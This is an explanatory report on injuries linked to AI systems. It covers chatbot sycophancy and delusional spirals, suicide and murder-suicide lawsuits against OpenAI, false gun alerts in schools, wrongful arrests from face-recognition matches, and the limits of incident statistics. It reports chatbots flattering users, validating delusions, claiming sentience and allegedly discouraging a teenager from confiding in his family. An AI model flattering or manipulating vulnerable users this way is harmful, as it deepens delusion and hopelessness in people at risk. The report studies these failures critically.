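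OpenAI said the updated GPT-4o validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of exposure could have affected many vulnerable people. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to mental health but did not identify any injuries. Removing the update did not eliminate sycophancy, and OpenAI later wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

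Agreement can strengthen a belief even when it carries no information. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that strangers are following her, and a chatbot agrees with her ten times. If she treats each agreement as separate evidence, twice as likely when the belief is true as when it is false, her odds double each time:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{99} \times 2^{10} \approx 10.3$$

Odds of 10.3 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything she wrote, its agreement is not evidence and the probability should still be 1%. Warning her about flattery may not be enough. Kartik Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model in 2026 to show that even a perfectly rational user who knows about sycophancy can be misled, because a chatbot can pick out true facts that favour the belief. Real users are not perfectly rational, and a delusion by definition resists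 evidence, so these calculations are better at describing how a belief might grow than how an illness works.

A chatbot can also deepen a user's hopelessness by agreeing with it. A therapist may acknowledge that a patient feels unloved without accepting that nobody loves him. A chatbot trained to sound warm can easily miss this distinction and tell a user that it makes sense to think nobody loves him.

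*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

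Many of the participants came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories, so the percentages don't describe ordinary users. It is also impossible to tell from the logs whether the chatbots' claims led to the users' delusions or the delusions prompted the claims. Each probably reinforced the other, because a language model bases its replies on the conversation so far.

Newer models have not eliminated the behaviour. *DelusionEval* (2026) drew 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. It had current models continue those conversations, and another language model judged that they still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. The test is demanding because each model takes over a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, and a newer model might have prevented the conversation from reaching that point.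 But a model that can't pull a user back is of little help to someone who is already deluded.

One lawsuit links conversations with ChatGPT to two deaths. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the case continue alongside a state suit by his mother's estate. The judge decided whether the two suits could run at the same time, not whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. The complaint also mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse, which the court may have to consider as other influences on Soelberg's state of mind.

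### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions an intention to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

Several things probably make chatbots less safe in very long conversations. Developers have more short conversations than very long ones to train and test models on, so a conversation of a thousand messages is unlike most of the examples they used. The model also predicts each reply from the text so far, which is mainly the developer's instructions at the start but later mostly the user's messages and the model's own replies. If those replies have become intimate or fatalistic, another reply in the same tone becomes more likely. And once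 a conversation is too long for the model to process at once, the software has to drop or condense the earlier part, which may contain the clearest warning.

Length would be dangerous even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a probability $p$ of being harmful and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in $n$ turns is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% over 10 turns, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. A developer who tests only ten-turn conversations could therefore find a harmful reply in about one conversation in a hundred and still release a chatbot that gives one to most of its heaviest users.

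In real conversations, a harmful reply stays in the context and influences the next one, so turns are not independent. Suppose harmful replies come in runs of 20, with the same overall rate of 0.1%. One hundred conversations of 1,000 turns each would still contain about 100 harmful replies, but these would fall in about five conversations instead of the 63 given by the formula. Most users would therefore be safer than under the formula, but a few would be in much more danger because they would read the same damaging message repeatedly.

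The rate of harmful replies can also rise as the conversation goes on. If it is 0.1% for the first 500 turns and 1% for the next 500, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 99.6%. Someone who has been awake all night talking to a chatbot may also be more easily hurt by the thousandth reply than by the same words in the first reply.

Experiments on ordinary tasks support the idea that models get worse when a conversation spreads over many turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and their colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, and split them into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. The 15 models' performance fell by 39% on average. The models did almost as well as with the complete instructions when they received all the pieces in one message, so spreading the instructions over several turns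 caused most of the loss. The models often guessed too early, then kept the guess after new information had made it wrong.

Most of the decline came from lower reliability. The models could still do well on a good run, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are able to do the tasks but misinterpret what the user means. They greatly reduced the decline with a method that turns the user's scattered messages into explicit instructions. If they are right, restating the important facts may improve a chatbot's performance in long conversations without a more capable model. Neither team studied distressed users, though, and a model can miss an earlier warning sign for different reasons than it misses a programming requirement.

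OpenAI has since tried something similar for people in danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In the company's tests, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% after it updated ChatGPT's training. For risks spread over several conversations, they improved by 39%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 64% to 96%, which would leave 4% unsafe.

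### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The parents allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and came to validate their son Adam's most destructive thoughts. The Center for Humane Technology advised the parents' lawyers, and its *Litigation Case Study* summarises only their side. It claims that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept him talking with follow-up questions. The number of his messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm allegedly rose tenfold over time, yet the conversation continued.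 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) adds the allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

If the allegation about the flags is correct, the classifier detected the danger but the fallback did not respond suitably, so a better classifier would not have fixed the problem. The sixfold figure alone doesn't distinguish helpful replies from harmful ones, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

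OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objects that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context. The company filed the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

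Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and undermine that advice in other replies, and OpenAI itself has described long conversations in which the system starts with the right answer and later gives a wrong one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, but the safeguards exist for users like him. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update of late April was released, so it cannot have contributed to his death, though earlier versions of GPT-4o could also be sycophantic.

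Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, quoting NBC News, reports that OpenAI also blamed any harm on Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It is hard to see this use as unforeseeable, because the company said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, so it evidently expected some users to be in crisis. Whether it did enough for them is a separate question for the court.

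No court has yet settled these arguments. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) grouped the Raine case with similar suits in San Francisco. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman chose the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By 1 December, the group had 33 suits, and the sides still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another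 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### Losing a chatbot that someone depends on

A company can also hurt users by changing a chatbot they are attached to. The chatbot's personality depends on a model that runs on the company's servers, so one update can alter it for everyone at once. Developers can't easily preserve that personality in a new model, because it comes from many details of training rather than a list of traits they can copy. Memory features, a consistent name and affectionate replies make the loss worse by strengthening the attachment.

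In February 2023, the company behind the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Many users found that a partner they had talked to for months or years suddenly rejected them or seemed to be someone else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed Replika users' posts and found more expressions of grief and poor mental health after the change than before. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, another companion app, when it closed later that year. Some were indifferent, while others mourned as they would for a person.

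Posts and surveys like these show distress but seldom a diagnosable disorder, and the people who post or respond are likely to be the most upset. Grief over a lost companion may also pass without lasting harm. The risk is probably greatest for isolated people who use the chatbot to cope with an illness, because the change adds to their distress while removing the support they relied on.

OpenAI faced the same problem on a larger scale in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model. After users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o's warmth attracted users but was also part of its danger, so keeping the model exposed them to more sycophancy, while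 removing it took away something that some of them relied on. More notice could make the loss easier, though nobody has tested how much notice vulnerable users need.

### What OpenAI's estimates count

OpenAI published the largest set of figures on distressed users in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares. Altman had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million that month, which gives the rough headcounts here:

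| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures count people who show signs of distress each week, not people injured by ChatGPT. It may have helped some of them, harmed others and made no difference to the rest. Distress is common without any chatbot. In a 2023 US government survey, 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. A person who shows several signs can also be counted in more than one row, and the same person may be counted again the next week.

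Detection errors could distort the totals in either direction. Suppose 250 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 200 people correctly and about 500 by mistake, so the total would match OpenAI's 0.07% even though most of the people flagged would show no such signs. These figures are hypothetical, but OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. The detector will also miss people who conceal their symptoms, which lowers the total.

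To estimate injuries, researchers would need to know how many users' mental health became worse than it would have been without ChatGPT. A first step would be to count how often people in distress receive a bad reply, but OpenAI's figures don't allow that either. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies to challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in real use, but didn't give the rate before or after the update.

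OpenAI did report rates for tests it had made deliberately hard. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the rate rose from 27% to 92%. The August model scored only 27% even though OpenAI had presented it as an advance over GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

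### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

Chatbots could make healthy people ill or make an existing illness worse, or people could happen to use them while becoming ill for other reasons. Lawyers and companies tend to argue for the first or last explanation. Most of the clinical evidence fits the second, but it isn't strong enough to rule out the others.

Joseph Pierre and colleagues published one of the better-documented cases in 2025. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could read the conversations, in which the chatbot encouraged this belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also been taking a prescribed stimulant and going without sleep, and both can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later, she became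 psychotic again after stopping the antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Because her medications had also changed, the relapse is not strong evidence that chatbots caused her psychosis.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, about 1 in 1,400, whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. The true number could be higher, because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio, television and the internet, but unlike a television, a chatbot replies and can add detail to the delusion.

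Recent lawsuits involve people with and without a reported history of mental illness. *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* (Berg, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who claims that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers say that he was healthy, with no history of mental-health problems, and that police found no family or emotional cause. Their account would support the view that a chatbot can make a healthy person ill, but families often don't know about an adolescent's suicidal thoughts, and no court has tested the evidence.

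People who use chatbots heavily may differ from other people from the start, and randomised trials could separate those differences from the effects of use. In a trial reported in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different types of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

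Companies already run experiments that could be adapted to measure psychological harm. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic update, it gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings with those of other users. If it had also compared signs of distress in the two groups over the following weeks, it could have measured whether the more agreeable model worsened people's mental health. A small trial might still miss a rare injury, but a test with millions of users could detect an effect that no hospital would notice.

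Some trials have found benefits. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it or join a waiting list. After four weeks of treatment and four more of optional use, depressive symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those with anxiety. People on the waiting list improved less.

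The Therabot trial compared users with people on a waiting list, which makes a treatment look better than a comparison with another kind of attention would. With 210 people over eight weeks, the trial was also too small and short to rule out rare or delayed injuries. Staff monitored the conversations, a protection most chatbot users lack, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written.

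## False alarms and mistaken identity

Detection systems can injure people who never chose to use them and may not know they exist. A school's camera system may wrongly flag a teenager as carrying a gun, or a face-recognition search may match a woman to a crime committed a thousand miles from her home. If the police treat the result as fact, they may point guns at the teenager or jail the woman. Neither can correct the error before the police arrive, because that is when they first learn of it.

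The detention itself can cause physical harm or serious distress. A frightened person held at gunpoint could also be shot if they run or reach into a pocket.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose a system screens one million people a day, and one person in ten million carries a gun. The system detects every gun, but it also raises an alarm for one harmless person in 100,000. These rates are invented. The system produces about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten days, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

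$$P(\text{gun given alarm}) = \frac{p \times d}{p \times d + (1-p) \times f}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who carry a gun (the base rate), $d$ is the share of guns the system detects and $f$ is the share of harmless people who set off an alarm.

The maker could truthfully advertise that this system clears 99.999% of harmless people, but its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in ten million, for half of its alarms to be right. If one person in 10,000 carried a gun, the same system would raise 100 true alarms a day and still only about ten false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. A trial in which actors carry guns past the camera every few minutes therefore greatly overstates how far an alarm in a school can be trusted.

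Human review can help a lot. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and forward every alarm set off by a real gun, the police get about one of each every ten days. Half of their responses are then justified instead of 1%, provided that dismissing an alarm stops the response.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Baltimore County, Maryland, has used Omnilert since 2023 to search images from its schools' security cameras for guns. The system covers about 9,500 cameras and has sent staff thousands of alerts. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, described a report by the state's inspector general for education that found fewer than 1% of the alerts required notifying the police. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer suing the county says the system produces 12 false positives a day. At that rate, each camera would average about one false alarm every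 two years, so a single camera can seem reliable even though the whole system raises false alarms daily.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the inspector general's figure as showing that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. That may be nearly right, but an alert that needed no police response isn't always a false positive. For example, the system could correctly detect an officer's own gun.

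On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice at Kenwood High School. He had a bag of Doritos. According to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, Omnilert's software flagged him at 7:04 p.m. with 90% confidence, and the company's reviewers approved the alert and forwarded it. If that score were well calibrated, nine in ten alerts with the same score would involve a gun. This seems unlikely given the county's record, though the scores of the other alerts aren't public.

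Accounts differ on what the software misidentified as a gun. The company said the lighting and other image problems made the bag look like one. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding an unidentified object near his hip.

By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police sergeant had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the cancellation should have ended the response. But the alert had also gone to the principal, for awareness only. At 7:17, she reported the alert to the school's police officer. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a "suspicious person with a weapon". Police pointed guns at the four teenagers, handcuffed them and searched them.

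The cancellation failed to stop the response because the principal's report bypassed the system that had recorded the cancellation. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, and any of them could start a second chain of calls. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed it only after talking to the police. A principal also sees far fewer alerts than the central safety staff, who handle them for every school, and so has less practice in recognising false ones.

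The responding officers might still have caught the error. The students' lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers at the scene doubting the alert after police had pointed guns at the teenagers.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials in November 2026. Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil-rights group representing them, presents their claim that the principal forwarded a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. Their lawyer calls this overriding the cancellation, but school officials said the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. No court has decided which account is right. Omnilert apologised for the students' fear and said that a cancelled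 alert must stay cancelled.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks for objects and does not consider race. That reasoning does not rule out bias, because a detector can make more errors with one group than another without using race as an input. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would test for this, but it would not show whether the adults would have responded differently to white students, which is the question the grandfather and the students' lawyer raise.

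A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students while officers searched the building, and the officers found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

### The gun that set off no alarm in Nashville

Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This is the usual argument for a low detection threshold. But a low threshold doesn't help if no camera captures the gun, as may have happened in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee.

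On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the school cafeteria, killing Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, and then himself. The district had a contract with Omnilert worth about $1 million, but Omnilert's system raised no alarm before the shots. District officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to CNN journalist Musa. Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible and denied that the software had failed to recognise it.

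If the gun was out of view, as the chief executive said, the software was not at fault, and the cause was where the cameras stood or how the student hid the gun. If it was in view but too far away, a better model or a sharper camera might have detected it. According to WPLN, the company has since blamed the district's choice of cameras, and argues that an alert on police officers' guns after the shooting proves that the system worked. But the officers had drawn their guns, so the alert shows only that the system could detect a visible gun there.

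Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and an installer in May 2026, according to NewsChannel 5. The gunman injured him, and the system can have contributed only if an alert would have given someone time to act. There is almost no time if the gun stays hidden until the first shot. The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and installed a second detection system in its middle and high schools. This may catch more guns, but more cameras will also produce more false alarms unless the false-alarm rate falls.

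### The arrest of Angela Lipps

A face recognition search can lead to an arrest much later and far from the camera. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for faces in a database, and returns the most similar faces. Police departments generally treat the result as a lead to investigate, but an officer who treats it as an identification may arrest someone whose only connection to the crime is resembling the person on camera.

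In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to steal from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos collected from the internet. It returned a photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* describes this search.

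West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone and forwarded the report to Fargo. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving-licence photo and social-media accounts, and Lipps became a suspect. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July. On 14 July, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's four children, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report on her lawsuit.

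Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. She wrote that no one interviewed her there. Officers then flew her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer produced bank records showing purchases in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after 163 days.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had taken steps "independent of AI" to identify Lipps. One was comparing photos, but this was a weak check because Clearview had selected her out of billions of photos for her resemblance to the woman on the card. A detective would probably notice a resemblance whether or not she was guilty. Bank records or her phone's location would have been much better evidence because they don't depend on her appearance. Lipps also says in her lawsuit that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not, which the detective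 could have checked in the same photos.

Zibolski acknowledged errors, explaining in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) that his detectives had assumed West Fargo used the state's own recognition system. The department now requires a commander to approve each search and allows only state or federal agencies to run it.

The match may not explain all 163 days. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Fargo police could not tell whether Lipps stayed in the Tennessee jail so long because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Her lawyers say that North Dakota officers received an email about the arrest the day it happened. Prosecutors can refile the charges, and in March 2026 Zibolski said he was still not certain that she was uninvolved. The bank records, however,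 are strong evidence that she did not carry out the thefts in person.

Lipps is one of at least 16 people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match, according to a count by Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, reported by Attack of the Fanboy. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number at over a dozen. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes avoid recording their use of the technology, so the true number is probably higher.

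In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a detective over his 2024 arrest for check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest. According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy against relying on a match alone, as West Fargo did. Such a policy doesn't prevent automation bias if nobody checks what other evidence the detective has.

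### What the accuracy figures leave out

NIST, the US standards institute, tests face-recognition algorithms on large collections of photos. In its recent tests, the best algorithms searched police portraits of 12 million people and failed to find the right person in roughly 0.1% of searches. That figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it doesn't mean that a match is 99.9% certain.

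If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in 600 of them. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the first candidate is the right person about 599 times. In the other 400 searches the first candidate is innocent, so about 40% of all first candidates are innocent people even though the algorithm almost never misses. NIST also measures how often a system returns a candidate when the person isn't in the database, using a minimum similarity score below which the system returns nobody. Police who ask for the most similar faces without such a minimum will get candidates for almost any photo.

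A larger database contains more convincing lookalikes. If an algorithm confuses two different people once in ten million comparisons, a search of one million photos will usually return no false match, but a search of three billion will return about 300. Lipps's case fits this pattern better than it fits a failure caused by a blurred image, because the search used a photo from an identification card.

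Other cases began with much worse pictures. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, after a search using a grainy still from a shop's security video returned his old driving-licence photo. In the police portraits that NIST uses, people face the camera in good light. A security camera often looks down from a ceiling at a small, blurred face, which leaves the algorithm with fewer details to tell similar people apart. NIST's tests show higher error rates for webcam images and side views. In experiments published in 2024, Aman Bhatta and colleagues found that either blurring the search photo or reducing its resolution could greatly increase false matches.

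Error rates also differ between racial groups. Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST reported in 2019 that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing one photo with another. Newer algorithms may do better, but Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that most people known to have been misidentified in the US are Black.

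People who check the candidates miss many errors. In 2015, David White and colleagues asked people to find a target among the most similar faces an algorithm had selected from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. The Fargo detective faced a similar task when he compared Lipps's photos with the video, because the software had already removed everyone who looked clearly different.

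### Evidence of psychological injury

Any distress that follows a wrongful arrest at least has a clear starting point. A month after the police response, Allen's grandfather told The Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where officers had detained him. More than a year after the event, the students' lawyer said they had flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety. Lipps claims in her lawsuit that she lives in fear of being taken away again, and that she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail.

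These accounts are believable, and flashbacks and avoidance are typical symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But the accounts come from relatives and from people seeking damages, and none includes a published diagnosis. Lipps also became homeless, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the arrest, though the same error would have caused both if the match led to her detention.

Research on ordinary policing links coercive encounters to distress. Amanda Geller and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,261 young men in New York City and found more symptoms of trauma and anxiety among those who reported more frequent and more intrusive police stops. The survey could not establish that the stops caused the symptoms, because men who were already distressed may have drawn more police attention or remembered the stops as worse.

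The evidence on long detention comes from more extreme cases than Lipps's. In 2004, the psychiatrist Adrian Grounds described 18 wrongly convicted men, most of whom had suffered post-traumatic stress disorder. They had typically spent years in prison, whereas Lipps spent about five months in jail. Lawyers had referred many of the men for assessment, so they may also have been more severely affected than other wrongly convicted people.

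## How often injuries happen, and compared with what

Sixteen known wrongful arrests after a face match could mean that such arrests are very rare or fairly common, depending on how many searches police ran and how many wrongful arrests never became public. Most of the injuries described so far raise the same problem. Calculating a rate requires dividing the number of injuries by the number of uses, and judging that rate also requires knowing how many people would have been hurt without the AI system.

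### What incident counts can support

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 253 incidents under "lack of capability or robustness", about a quarter of the 988 with labels. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count like this can't measure risk because it also depends on how much people use the systems and how likely they are to report harm. The same is true of the number of FDA reports on TruDi.

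Self-driving cars show how much such a database can leave out. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in it from July 2014 to February 2025. Companies reported far more to NHTSA. After removing duplicates and irrelevant records, IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, counted 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 alone. Most were minor, so journalists had little reason to cover them. The reports also arrived an average of 170 days late, which makes recent months look safer than they were.

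Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for these distortions statistically and concluded that the corrections were not good enough to produce a rate. They suggest that experts instead sort each type of incident into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". Public-health agencies classify epidemics in this way when their case counts are unreliable.

The database also includes allegations, so a lawsuit against a chatbot company can count as an incident years before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed to the injury.

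The largest collection of cases about children has similar limits. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving people under 18. They recorded the main harm to the child as psychological in 409 incidents and physical in 85. They judged the main cause to be a general failure of robustness or reliability in 128 and an invented answer in 47. They more often blamed use in a setting unsuitable for children (398) or malicious use (228).

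If those proportions are roughly right, better models alone would not have prevented most of the reported harm. That conclusion is tentative because the researchers often disagreed about causes before settling on a label, and they recorded only one cause per incident.

Jiao and colleagues' 409 cases of psychological harm and 85 of physical harm don't show that AI injures children psychologically about five times as often as physically. They classified the suicide of a 14-year-old who had grown attached to a chatbot as physical harm, because it ended in death, and the handcuffing of the student with the bag of chips as loss of autonomy. Their examples of physical harm include a Waymo car that failed to stop for a school bus, which endangered children but didn't necessarily hurt any. The psychological group includes 62 cases of exposure to disturbing or unsuitable content, which isn't always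 an injury.

The researchers also warn that their counts don't measure how often children come to harm. Public reports more often describe sudden, alarming events than a dependency that develops privately. The collection is better evidence of what can go wrong and which failures deserve closer study.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a company does count every use and finds no injuries. If each use has a probability $p$ of causing one, the chance of getting through $n$ uses without any is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

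$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the source of the rule of thumb in earlier sections.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the US were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on close to 100 deaths.

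*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and NHTSA estimated about 1.2 for 2024. At 1.2, the requirement is 250 million miles:

$$\frac{3}{1.2 / 100{,}000{,}000} = 250{,}000{,}000$$

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company's safety page. That would be just enough to compare their death rate with the US rate if nobody had died in a crash involving one of them. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts in this comparison because US death rates also include crashes in which a car was merely present.

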